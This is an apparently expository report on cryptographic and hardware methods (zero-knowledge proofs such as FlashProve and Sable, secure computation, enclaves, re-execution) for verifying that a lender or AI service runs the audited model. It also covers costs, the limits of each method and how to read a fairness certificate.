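Sumcheck also reduces the provider's work on matrix products, which account for most of a language model's multiplications. One step of Qwen2.5-32B multiplies 4,096 rows of 5,120 numbers, one row per token, by a table of 5,120 × 27,648 weights, which takes 580 billion multiplications. To check the result, the auditor picks a random combination of the result's entries, which reduces the product to one sum with 5,120 terms. The provider can prepare that sum with about 160 million multiplications, about 3,600 times fewer than the product takes.

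### Lookup tables and rounding

Between the matrix products, the model computes exponentials, square roots and divisions. Proof systems handle these with public lookup tables, as ExpProof does for LIME's weights. Wang's tables have 65,536 entries each, and the provider must prove that every value it used is in them.

Sable does this with a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains the numbers 0 to 9, and the provider looked up 2, 2 and 5. It declares that it used the entry 2 twice and the entry 5 once. The auditor picks a random Z, and the proof shows that

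1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5).

If the provider had used 11, the left side would include 1/(Z − 11), which no table entry could balance. For a table of inputs and outputs, the proof first combines each pair into one number, using another random number from the auditor.

Proof systems calculate modulo a prime, which can let false values go undetected. Modulo 101, for example, 101 copies of 1/(Z − 11) add up to zero, so a check would miss the false value 11 if a provider used it exactly 101 times. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a proof for 4,096 tokens needs 108 billion lookups, so Solberg splits the lookups into 103 groups, each with fewer lookups than the prime.

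Most of these lookups check the integer model's rounding and size limits, which apply at nearly every step, rather than exponentials. In total, Sable needs about 26 million lookups per token. The arithmetic is also slower than in ordinary serving. Graphics processors have special circuits for multiplying 8-bit numbers, but the proof needs many multiplications of 124-bit numbers, each taking dozens of ordinary operations.

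Memory is another constraint, because the intermediate numbers for a text of 16,384 tokens would fill several terabytes. Sable stores only those that pass from one layer to the next and recalculates the rest as needed, so it works through each layer three times.

Proofs take longer per token for long texts because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones. Sable took 253 seconds to prove the model's computation on four texts of 4,096 tokens together, but 398 seconds for one text of 16,384 tokens.

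### Early systems

zkLLM, published in 2024, brought these methods to models of a useful size. Solberg reports that it took 803 seconds on an A100 graphics processor to prove LLaMA-2-13B on 2,048 tokens, after a one-time commitment that took 986 seconds. The proof hid the weights.

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) targeted smaller models. According to Solberg, the system produced a proof for GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues argue in *DeepProve* (2026) that neither zkGPT nor zkLLM covers a full reply, because zkGPT proves a single token and zkLLM concentrates on particular parts of the calculation.

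DeepProve covers every token of a reply without repeating the way the model generated it. A language model generates one token at a time and processes its earlier text again at each step, so proving each step would take a lot of computation. Once the reply is finished, the provider can instead run the model over the prompt and reply together in a single pass. The proof shows that, at each position in the reply, the model would have produced the token that comes next. Sable uses the same method.

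Gailly and colleagues measured proving speeds of about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Verification took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Splitting the work across several machines raised the proving speed to up to 1,855 tokens per minute.

### FlashProve

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the model at the centre of the leaderboard dispute. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means that each token uses only a small part of the network, about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights. FlashProve loads the model in layer-sized pieces, so it needs only one 80 GB graphics processor and about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

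Pogorelec reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a common AI processor. It handles 24 requests of 1,024 tokens at a time, and Solberg puts the time for such a batch at 223 seconds. A lender could give an applicant the decision immediately, but the proof would follow almost four minutes later. Each proof is about 19 MB. Checking one takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread and 17 seconds on 24 threads, so an auditor with many proofs would finish sooner by checking them in parallel than by using all the threads on one proof at a time.

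Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The baseline is a fast 8-bit version of the same model on eight H100s. Song specifies that the comparison is for reading a prompt, which is much faster per token than writing a reply. The two ratios imply that ordinary serving processes roughly 8,000 to 10,000 prompt tokens per second on each GPU.

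The lender's instructions and the application must together fit in the window of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 English words. By default, the proof covers only the token that the model ranks highest after reading this text. That is enough for a loan decision if the lender instructs the model to answer with a single token for "yes" or "no". A refusal letter of 200 tokens would need 200 such proofs. FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply, but it doesn't require each one to be the highest-ranked, so the provider has some freedom over the wording. Neither mode checks random sampling, and a provider can cut a reply short and still prove what remains.

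FlashProve's integer model also differs from the 16-bit original, ranking a different token first at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. Solberg notes that the developers ran no tests on actual tasks, so nobody knows what share of loan decisions would change. That share could be much smaller than these percentages, because ordinary text has many places where two words fit almost equally well, but applicants near the cut-off are the most likely to be affected.

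The developers proved the protocol's soundness, completeness and zero-knowledge property in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean, which gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof. They don't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. They also haven't formally verified the program that makes the proofs. An error in that program couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights.

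### Sable

Sable, also from November 2026, covers more of each reply but does not hide the model. On one RTX PRO 6000, a graphics processor with 96 GB of memory, it proved a 4,096-token text from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. At a public rental price of $2.50 an hour, the proof cost 6.4 cents. The cost fell to 4.4 cents per text when one proof covered four such texts. A single text of 16,384 tokens cost 28 cents.

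The proof shows that the model chose every token of the reply correctly and stopped where it should have. It also covers random sampling, which added only 304 lookups to the 108 billion and made no measurable difference to the time.

Solberg reports that a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model on Sable's own software, and that the 4,096-token proof took about 90 times as long as running an ordinary 8-bit version on standard software. The second figure is close to FlashProve's.

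The integer model is also slower than the ordinary 8-bit version in everyday serving. With 32 requests at a time, it produced 213 tokens per second, compared with 366 for the 8-bit version on the same processor. This slowdown affects every request, whether or not anyone asks for a proof. The integer model was still slightly faster than the original 16-bit model, which produced 196 tokens per second.

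Greater accuracy would make the proofs slower. Sable's integer model picked a different token from the original model about three times as often as the ordinary 8-bit version did. Solberg found that storing some of the numbers in the attention step with 12 bits instead of 8 would close 37% of the gap in prediction quality. Solberg estimated that this would increase proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384.

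The main obstacle to using Sable for a lender's secret model is that its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Roughly 19,000 proofs reveal all the weights, and an audit with 10,000 separate proofs would produce more than half that number. The proofs also expose intermediate values from the calculation, so the auditor must be someone who is allowed to see the applicants' data. Each proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

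Solberg plans to solve both problems with recursion, in which a second, much shorter proof shows that the first one passes verification. The finished version would also hide the weights, but so far only one component exists, a proof of the hash function that the verifier uses. At its measured speed, this component would add about 5.5 seconds.

Dividing the proving time by the number of tokens, and by the number of weights each token uses, allows a rough comparison. The figures are Solberg's:

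| System and model | Weights used per token | Text | Processor | Proving time | Picoseconds per weight and token | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2-13B | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 tokens | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 | No |
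| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 6.27 | No |

FlashProve and Sable are about 50 times faster than zkLLM by this measure, partly because they ran on newer processors. The last row shows that a mixture of experts doesn't always make proofs much faster. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses a tenth as many weights per token as Qwen2.5-32B, but its proof took almost as long. The proof must still handle the commitment to all 30 billion weights, and using fewer experts per token doesn't reduce the work in the attention step.

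### FlashProve-Next and checking a sample

FlashProve-Next, Song's floating-point design, saves computation by proving only a random sample of the operations. After each reply, the provider commits to a record of the intermediate results, and a hash of the commitment determines which pieces it has to prove.

The number of pieces depends on how much cheating the auditor will tolerate. If half the work is false, a sample of 105 pieces misses all of it with probability 2^−105. But the provider can alter its commitment slightly and try again until it gets a lucky sample. Song allows for 2^64 attempts, which still leaves the provider at most a 2^−41 chance of escaping detection. There are three separate groups of checks, so the total is 315 pieces. Catching a provider that falsifies only a tenth of the work requires 2,073.

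These numbers are the same for a short reply and a long one, so the method should have its greatest advantage with large models and long texts, but the measurements don't yet show this. Song proved a model with 0.6 billion weights in 450 seconds, using only 153 checks and a random seed from an outside source. Sable proved the complete calculation of a model 50 times as large in about a fifth of that time, but did not hide the weights. The fast version that Song timed has not been fully proven to hide them either. A test on a live service with a 30-billion-weight model took 1.5 seconds, but it covered only one type of check and used public weights.

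Ordinary rounding errors should not cause an honest provider to fail the checks. They never did in Song's tests on five models, which covered 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and 1.96 million rows of other operations. Deliberate shortcuts are more worrying. In an 80-layer model, a provider could replace the intermediate results for the early part of a text with zeros, starting at the seventh layer. Song estimates that this would save about 70% of the work of reading the text, while the checks might count only about 4% of the calculation as false. Nobody has measured how much it would damage the replies. Song excludes this attack from the guarantee because it would make sense only as a way of deceiving this particular proof system.

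### Measurements and projections

Song labels every claim as measured, estimated, proved, assumed or open. Other work on these proofs needs the same care, because projected times can be far from real ones. Before building Sable, Solberg used the number of operations and the capacity of the hardware to predict that it would take 38 seconds for 4,096 tokens. It took 92.5 seconds, partly because the prediction left out the delays between thousands of small steps.

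NanoZK's proving times for GPT-2 are projections. NanoZK splits the model into layers and proves each one separately, so that many processors can work in parallel. The largest complete layer tested represents each token by 128 numbers and took 94 seconds to prove on an ordinary processor. GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token. For that size, the paper projects 68 seconds per layer on a graphics processor, which comes to about 14 minutes for all 12 layers, or two minutes with 12 graphics processors. These projections depend on speedups that others reported for larger calculations.

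Published timings can also be hard to verify. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* examined the claims of Attestable, a company that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had made such proofs practical. Attestable describes its benchmarks, run on one H100, as alpha results. The article also cites a preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one processor core but doesn't describe the experiment.

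### A budget for an audit

Suppose the lender uses a model like Maverick, and the auditor wants proof of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, each on an application of 1,024 tokens, for a total of 10.24 million tokens. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would take 93,000 seconds, or about 26 hours, on one H100. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the computing for the audit costs about $78. Without proofs, the model would process the same applications in about 20 minutes in ordinary serving.

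The proofs would fill 188 GB, and checking them would take about 58 hours on a single thread, or a few hours on a machine that checks 24 at once. The lender also needs 39 minutes to commit to the model.

The table applies the same speed and price to the sample sizes from earlier steps of the audit and to two kinds of continuous service:

| What the provider proves | Decisions | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
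|---|---|---|---|
| One audit of 10,000 people | 10,000 | 26 | $78 |
| Audit with a sampling margin of 0.02 (10,400 per group) | 20,800 | 54 | $161 |
| Audit with a sampling margin of 0.01 (41,500 per group) | 83,000 | 215 | $640 |
| One OATH-style check of live records | 7,600 | 20 | $59 |
| Every decision for a year, 1,000 a day | 365,000 | 944 | $2,800 |
| Every request for a year, a million a day | 365 million | 944,000 | $2.8 million |

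Even the largest of these audits costs less than most companies would pay for a day of an auditor's time. A lender with 1,000 applicants a day could afford to prove every decision, at less than a cent each. With a model this large, the lender's difficulty is fitting each application into 1,024 tokens. Sable accepts longer texts, but only a lender whose model is already public could use it safely. Proving 10,000 texts of 4,096 tokens with Sable would cost about $640 one at a time or $440 in groups of four.

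A general-purpose AI service, by contrast, earns very little from each request. With a million short requests a day, it would need 108 H100s running constantly to make the proofs, compared with one or two to read the prompts. A company that already uses 10,000 processors to read prompts would need at least 700,000 more for the proofs, which makes proving every request infeasible at that scale.

Such a service can still prove a random sample of its answers. If an outside source of randomness picked 1,000 of the day's million requests after the service had signed its answers, the proofs would take 2.6 H100-hours. If the service had used another model for 1% of its requests, and every such request in the sample failed its check, the chance of catching the substitution would be above 99.99% (1 − 0.99^1,000). FlashProve could do this for one-token answers.

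## Secure computation and trusted hardware as alternatives to proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs keep the lender's weights secret, but the lender has to see the audit set, so the auditor needs fresh data every time. For large language models, generating a proof also takes dozens of times as much computing as generating the answer. Secure multiparty computation and trusted hardware can keep both the weights and the audit set secret, and hardware can do it at close to the model's normal speed. But secure computation requires the public to trust two organisations not to conspire, and trusted hardware requires it to trust the company that made the chip.

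### Calculating with split secrets

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private data while learning nothing except the result. Many protocols split each secret into shares that look random. Suppose an applicant's record holds a 1 for a woman and a 0 for a man, and all sums are modulo 100, meaning that we keep only the last two digits. A woman sends a random number, 37, to a regulator and 64 to the lender, because 37 + 64 = 101, which becomes 1. A man sends 81 to the regulator and 19 to the lender, which add up to 0. The regulator's shares add up to 18 and the lender's to 83. The two totals add up to 1, so both sides know that one applicant is a woman but not which one.

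Each side can add shares by itself, but they have to exchange messages to multiply two secrets. Counting the approved women means multiplying every hidden label by a hidden decision.

Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, applied this technique to fairness audits. They wanted to measure discrimination without making people tell a company their race or sex, which the company may have no legal right to collect. For the lender, their scheme works like this:

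1. Users send their ordinary data to the regulator and split their group labels between the regulator and the lender.
2. The lender enters its weights as a secret input. The joint calculation tests the model for fairness and hashes the weights.
3. The regulator learns whether the model passed and keeps the hash as a certificate.
4. An applicant who doubts a refusal can challenge it. The lender enters its weights again, and if the hash matches, the joint calculation runs the model on her data. The regulator compares the result with the decision she received.

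A lender that has switched from model A to model B can't enter B's weights, because their hash would differ from A's. If it enters A's weights, the challenge exposes every refusal of an applicant whom A would have approved. But the switch goes unnoticed until one of those applicants complains.

On a laptop, certifying a logistic regression model took less than a second for datasets of 512 to 65,536 people, excluding some preparation. But the test is weak, because it limits how strongly the model's raw score varies with group membership and doesn't count approvals. A lender could therefore pass by shrinking all the weights without changing any decision, which also defeats FairZK's score. Kilbertus and colleagues saw one of their own training methods satisfy the limit by shrinking the weights. Their security proof assumes that the lender and the regulator both follow the protocol and don't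 collude. If the two pooled their shares, they could read every applicant's label.

Segal and colleagues allow for a lender that breaks the rules. Their test counts the model's answers on the regulator's data, which the lender never sees, so the regulator can reuse the data in several audits. If the model passes, the regulator signs its hash. The lender and the applicant then compute each later decision jointly, and the computation also returns a newly computed hash of the model. The applicant's software checks this hash against the regulator's signature, so she can detect a switched model even if she had no reason to suspect one.

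The lender in this design sees neither the application nor the decision. This privacy might suit a patient using a diagnostic service, but a lender has to know whom it is lending to.

### Why a calculation with every client scales badly

Franzese and colleagues say the main limit of this approach is that it needs secure computation with every client. The applicant's device has to exchange messages with the lender for as long as the model runs, and each decision requires hashing the whole model again. Segal and colleagues estimate that the hashing adds about 25% to a secure computation that is already slow, but they published no running times. The applicant gets no decision until the computation finishes, whereas OATH's audits can wait until the end of the month.

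Putting all the applicants into a single calculation would be worse, because the work required rises steeply with the number of parties and everyone would have to be online at the same time.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) reduces the problem with a system called Arc, which uses the joint calculation only for disputes. Training produces a short cryptographic receipt that links the model to its training data. When a client gets a prediction, Arc extends the receipt to cover her input and the result, and she keeps it. If she later asks for an explanation or a fairness check, a few computing parties carry it out under secure computation, after checking that the data owners and the model owner have supplied the same inputs as before. This check is up to 10,000 times faster than earlier methods based on hashes or other commitments. At least one of the computing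 parties must be honest. A dishonest party can still stop the audit, but the others will know which one did it.

Other designs avoid running the model jointly. In the oblivious audits of Godinot and colleagues, cryptography hides only which answers the auditor reads. In *P2NIA*, by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the provider gives the auditor differentially private synthetic records. No later calculation can weaken that privacy protection, so the auditor can compute any number of fairness measures from the records, but it still has to trust the decisions that the provider reports.

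### Secure computation in production at LinkedIn

The most mature system protects the privacy of LinkedIn's members from the company's own analysts. LinkedIn wanted to know whether its ranking models treat racial groups alike, but only about 6% of its American members had stated their race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how two LinkedIn teams measure this together. One team uses surnames, locations and members' own statements to estimate the probability that a member belongs to each group, while the other holds the models' scores and outcomes.

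The teams match their records under double encryption. The second team then encrypts its outcomes with a scheme that lets others add them, or multiply them by known numbers, without decrypting them. Suppose three members belong to a group with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and the first two had favourable outcomes. The first team computes the encrypted sum 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 0, and the second decrypts only the total, 1.1. Dividing this by the sum of the probabilities, 1.8, gives an estimated favourable rate of 61% for the group.

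This is fast enough for a large company because the encrypted part is simple arithmetic on outcomes, and the models run as usual. But because the encrypted part doesn't cover the models, it wouldn't detect that a team had reported false outcomes. A lender and a census office could measure a gap this way without seeing each other's records, but the auditor would still need signed records like OATH's to know that the decisions were real.

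Running a whole language model under secure computation is far harder. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted data, as too slow by several orders of magnitude. Multiparty computation would probably have similar problems, according to the paper, because its message traffic grows quickly with model size. The paper's system therefore runs the model on trusted hardware, and the paper suggests secure computation only for small steps, such as adding up scores.

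When a service runs a model privately, the client can detect a switch to another model with little overhead. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the client hides three test tokens at random places in the prompt and compares the model's scores for them with stored scores from the genuine model. The provider can't see where the tokens are, and has about a one in 177,000 chance of guessing their positions in a 100-token prompt. Ordinary rounding changed the scores by at most 11 on the paper's scale, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471.

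Pal and colleagues report that a variant of the method was about 15 times faster than the best proof system they compared it with, but FlashProve and Sable are probably at least as fast as that variant. The method also requires public weights, so the lender couldn't use it.

### How a chip vouches for a program

With trusted hardware, a processor sets aside a protected area, called an enclave, and encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program the enclave is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an outsider can rely on such a statement.

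The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for that key. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip then signs a report containing these hashes, called measurements, along with a random number from the person who requested the report and a public key the enclave has just created. The random number shows that the report is new. Anyone who encrypts data with the public key knows only this enclave can read it.

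The measurements are useful only if people know which software they correspond to. Developers therefore publish source code that always compiles to exactly the same file. Anyone can compile it and compare the hashes, so a single honest person can expose a substituted program. But the chip's lowest layer of software is closed source, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that part.

### Linking the audit to live decisions

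Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use measurements to tie a deployed model to its audit.

1. If the model is too large for the enclave, an enclave first makes a compressed version, and the chip signs the hashes of both.
2. For the audit, the auditor and the lender check the enclave's attestation. The auditor then sends its encrypted test program and data, and the lender sends its encrypted model.
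3. The enclave runs the test. The chip signs a statement with the hashes of the model, the test program and the data, along with the result, and the statement goes into a public log.
4. For live decisions, a new enclave fetches the statement from the log. The lender loads its model, and the enclave hashes it and stops if the hash differs from the audited one.
5. Each applicant receives her decision with an attestation that covers the model's hash, her application, the decision and the audit result.

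If the lender loads model B, the enclave stops. If the lender runs B on another machine, it has no attestation to give the applicant. Like a proof of inference, attestation helps only applicants whose software checks what they receive.

Trusted hardware avoids two difficulties of proofs. An enclave can run a model in ordinary floating point, so the lender doesn't need an integer version. The measurements can also cover the input processing and the cut-offs if the lender runs the whole decision procedure inside the enclave. The lender doesn't see the audit set, so it can't forge training data to suit that set, though the rules still have to limit the number of attempts.

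In the optional first step, Schnabl and colleagues allow a provider to audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, and they treat the audit result as a valid approximation. This is risky for loans because the two versions can produce different decisions for applicants near the cut-off, so a lender should audit and deploy the same version.

### What enclaves cost

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, in Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which use ordinary processors without a graphics processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores outside it, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor and about 110 times slower, at 1.84 tokens per second. The paper's summary gives the cost ratio as 21.7, but according to its table, that is the ratio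 between the ordinary processor outside the enclave and the graphics processor.

Graphics processors that support enclaves themselves, such as NVIDIA's H100, avoid most of that overhead. Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA publication that puts the overhead at less than 5%, and *IMMACULATE* cites a later measurement of about 20%. Both figures are tiny compared with FlashProve's overhead.

Trask and colleagues used an H100 enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on part of AILuminate, a private collection of safety tests from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model on its own secret prompts. The evaluators didn't see the weights, and Google didn't see the prompts. If one side also wants to hide some of its code, the enclave restricts that code to approved functions that can't send data out. An earlier trial in 2024,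 with Anthropic and the British AI safety institute, used only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of test data.

The pilot shows that a company will put a commercial model into such an enclave. It doesn't address model switching, because the enclave shuts down after the test and Gemini users can't check whether the same weights produce the responses they get.

### Trust in the chip and its surroundings

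According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. In their pilot, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators' protection depended on the chipmakers and the software. A cloud company independent of the model's owner and the auditor would be a better host for an audit.

Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on such chips, and vendors' threat models generally exclude attackers who can tamper with the hardware. A lender that keeps the machine in its own building could be such an attacker, which is another reason to use an independent host. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign attestations for programs that never ran.

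Software flaws are easier to deal with, because the attestation shows which versions are running and an auditor can reject those with known faults. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that people can later choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, since one broken chip is enough to reveal the weights.

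### Lighter checks

Some methods save computing by checking only part of the work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks random paths through a network, which reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The paper also describes a method in which a client asks two competing servers to run the same model. If their answers differ, the client compares their intermediate results at the halfway point. If those agree, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this about 20 times narrows a calculation of a million steps to a single disputed step, which the client can check herself. At least one server has to be honest, and both need the weights, so the lender would have to give its model to another company.

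*IMMACULATE* proves only the answers to the auditor's disguised queries and slows the service by about 1%. It doesn't need an integer model. The provider commits to a high-precision version of the model and proves how far the scores behind an answer are from those that version would have given. A substituted model produces larger differences than rounding does. Even if the test recognised only one false answer in 100, about 3,000 queries would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of its answers.

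However, the design assumes that the provider cheats to save on computing or to overcharge, and it excludes providers that would spend more to serve a different model. The lender profits from model B's decisions, whatever B costs to run. It might also use B for far fewer than a tenth of its applicants.

The simplest check is to give an inspector the weights, so that they can rerun a random sample of signed decisions and compare the results. For a small model, this takes almost no time. With floating-point models, the inspector has to tolerate small differences in the scores, but these change a decision only when the score is very close to the cut-off. For language models, Solberg describes TOPLOC, in which the server hashes features of the model's intermediate results and a verifier with the weights checks that its own results are close enough.

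*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning. The provider commits to every training step and seals the complete record. The auditor then picks random parts of the record, and the provider hands over the saved model and data needed to repeat those steps. If the provider falsified 1% of all the steps, checking 459 chosen by a simple random draw would catch it 99% of the time. But the same check would miss a single false step among 10,000 about 95% of the time. The tested version also can't show that the training examples came from the committed dataset.

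Re-execution reveals everything to the inspector, so most providers would refuse it. An enclave could rerun the decisions instead, if the provider trusts the enclave's chip more than it trusts the inspector.

### Hardware now, or proofs

Supporters of trusted hardware point out that it can already handle the models companies use. Schnabl and colleagues want regulators to be able to require a certificate before a model goes into service, instead of punishing harm afterwards. They expect costs to fall as more graphics processors support enclaves. Trask and colleagues argue that the guarantee doesn't have to be absolute, because a user who thinks the cloud company and the chipmaker have too little to gain from conspiring can be highly confident in the result.

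Solberg argues for proofs because only a cryptographic proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone, and anyone can check it at any later time without the weights. An applicant who goes to court years after a refusal wouldn't have to show that a particular chip was still secure on the day of the refusal. *IMMACULATE* adds that relying on trusted hardware might force companies using other accelerators, such as Google's TPUs, to redesign their systems at great expense.

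Proofs for the lender's small models take so little computation that there is little reason to trust a chipmaker instead. A service that runs a large language model could generate every answer in an enclave and prove a random sample of them, which would expose widespread model switching even if somebody had broken the chip's security. With FlashProve or Sable, the enclave would have to run the integer version of the model, because the proofs apply only to that version.

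| Method | What one has to trust | Weights hidden from the auditor | Catches a switched model | Overhead | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Cryptographic assumptions and the proof software | Yes | In every decision that somebody checks | Seconds to minutes for audits of small models; about 72 times ordinary serving for FlashProve | Research prototypes |
| Secure multiparty computation | Provider and regulator don't collude | Yes | When a client challenges a decision, or always if every decision is a joint calculation | Under a second to certify logistic regression; impractical for large language models | In production within LinkedIn, for statistics on outcomes; prototypes for outside audits |
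| Trusted hardware | Chipmaker, host of the machine and the enclave's software | Yes | In every decision whose attestation somebody checks | 5% to 20% on an H100, by cited figures | Chips on sale; pilot with a proprietary model reported in 2026 |
| Proofs of a few disguised queries | Provider cheats often and can't recognise the auditor | Yes | Only if it is widespread | About 1% | Research prototypes |
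| Re-execution | Inspector keeps the weights secret | No | In every decision that the inspector reruns | One more run of the model per checked decision | Simple for small models; prototypes for fine-tuning |

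## How to read a certificate: the exact claim, the software behind it and its standing in law

An applicant or a court will usually see only the resulting certificate, whichever of these methods the lender uses. The lender could get the fictional certificate below for model A with a fresh audit set, a target θ of 0.05 and a sampling margin of 0.02.

### A certificate, line by line

| Entry | What the certificate states | How to read it |
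|---|---|---|
| System | Consumer loan system 4.2, commitment 7f3a…c91e | The full string identifies the system. The name doesn't, because the lender can give it to another model. |
| Contents of the commitment | Weights, input processing, cut-offs, automatic override rules, rule for assigning applicants to versions | The lender can change anything missing from this list without invalidating the certificate. |
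| Commitment logged | 2 March 2026 | This date must come before the draw. |
| Metric | Demographic parity gap between men and women, in automatic decisions | It compares approval rates and ignores who would have repaid. |
| Proved result | Gap on the audit set at most 0.09 | The exact gap stays secret. |
| Inferred result | Gap in the sampled population at most 0.13, error probability 0.001 | This follows from statistics and is only as good as the sampling. |
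| Groups | Sex as stated by the applicant; the 6% who stated none are left out | The lender may treat those 6% differently. |
| Audit data | 10,400 men and 10,400 women, drawn at random from online applications to five lenders, July to December 2025 | Telephone applicants are not covered, and this lender's applicants may differ from the other four's. |
| Audit data drawn | 9 March 2026, by joint coin toss | The lender couldn't have fitted its model to these people. |
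| Attempts | First submission, none failed or withdrawn | The error probability holds for one attempt. |
| Proof software | Verifier 2.3, hash of the proved program, record of the setup | If someone finds a flaw in this version, the proof needs redoing. |
| Valid until | 8 March 2027, or any earlier change to the committed system | Later decisions need a new certificate. |

The zero-knowledge proof supports only one of these entries, the proved result. The public log is the evidence for the date of the commitment, and most of the other entries, including where the applications came from, rely on the auditor's signature.

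The target of 0.05 doesn't appear in the certificate, and the lender would mislead people by advertising a gap "certified below 0.05". A model with a true gap of 0.08 would pass this audit about 93% of the time. The error probability is the chance that a model with a gap above 0.13 would pass. It is easily mistaken for the chance that a model that passed has a gap that large, which also depends on how many such models lenders submit.

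If a certificate doesn't say when the audit data was drawn, the reader should assume that the provider knew the data in advance and could have forged its training data to suit. According to Luck and colleagues, a company that audits another's model typically discloses the test data, and nothing requires the provider to finish its model before then.

Song's design for language-model services shows how precise such a claim can be. A valid proof there means that the provider holds a record of a computation that fits the committed configuration and produced the reply, apart from a stated share of errors. It doesn't show which processor did the work. Song also lists what the proof doesn't establish, such as whether information from outside tools was true. The lender's certificate needs the same warning about credit reports. If a credit bureau has mixed up two people's debts, every proof will still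 be valid, because the committed model will have run correctly on the figures it was given.

### What can go wrong outside the claim

The certificate covers automatic decisions, which staff may override. If loan officers turn down 60 of the 580 women whom model A approves, and none of the men, the final gap is 0.08. An auditor could detect the difference by counting signed final decisions, but only if the lender records them.

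Missing group labels can hide a gap, just as wrong ones can. Suppose 10% of women and 2% of men leave the question about sex blank. The lender refuses all of them and approves 60% of the remaining women and 60% of the remaining men. A certificate that leaves out people without a label would show a gap of zero, although the lender approves 54% of all women and 58.8% of all men. A reader should look for the number of people left out and, if possible, their approval rate.

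The population can change too, as in the earlier example of layoffs in an industry that employs mostly women. The expiry date only limits how long such a change can go unnoticed.

The same decisions can be fair by one metric and unfair by another. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 men and 700 of the 1,000 women in a sample would repay. Model A approves 600 men, of whom 590 would repay, and 580 women, of whom 440 would. The demographic parity gap is 0.02, but the model approves 84% of the men who would repay and only 63% of the women who would. It therefore falls far short of what statisticians call "equal opportunity", which requires those two rates to be equal.

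A lender also can't always satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Suppose 70% of men and 60% of women would repay. A lender that predicted this perfectly and approved exactly those people would have no gap in equal opportunity but a demographic parity gap of 0.10. Someone other than the lender should decide which gap matters, because the lender can compute every metric on its own records beforehand and propose the one on which its model looks best. The lender shouldn't choose which groups to compare either, since a model can treat men and women alike overall and still refuse women of one ethnic group far more often than others.

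### Constraints left out of the program

A proof system checks only the constraints, which are the equations that a programmer or a compiler wrote to describe the model and the fairness test. If a constraint is missing, the proof is still valid, but it proves something weaker than the certificate states.

Suppose scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the proof has to show that an applicant reached the cut-off of 60. Proof systems have no "greater than" operation, so the lender supplies the score minus the cut-off, and the constraints require this difference to lie between 0 and 40. If the programmer forgets that requirement, a woman who scored 45 is counted as approved, because her difference of −15 becomes 86 in arithmetic modulo 101 and the program accepts it. A lender using model B could count 130 refused women as approved this way and show 580 approvals instead of 450. Ordinary tests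 would miss the mistake because an honest lender never supplies a difference outside that range.

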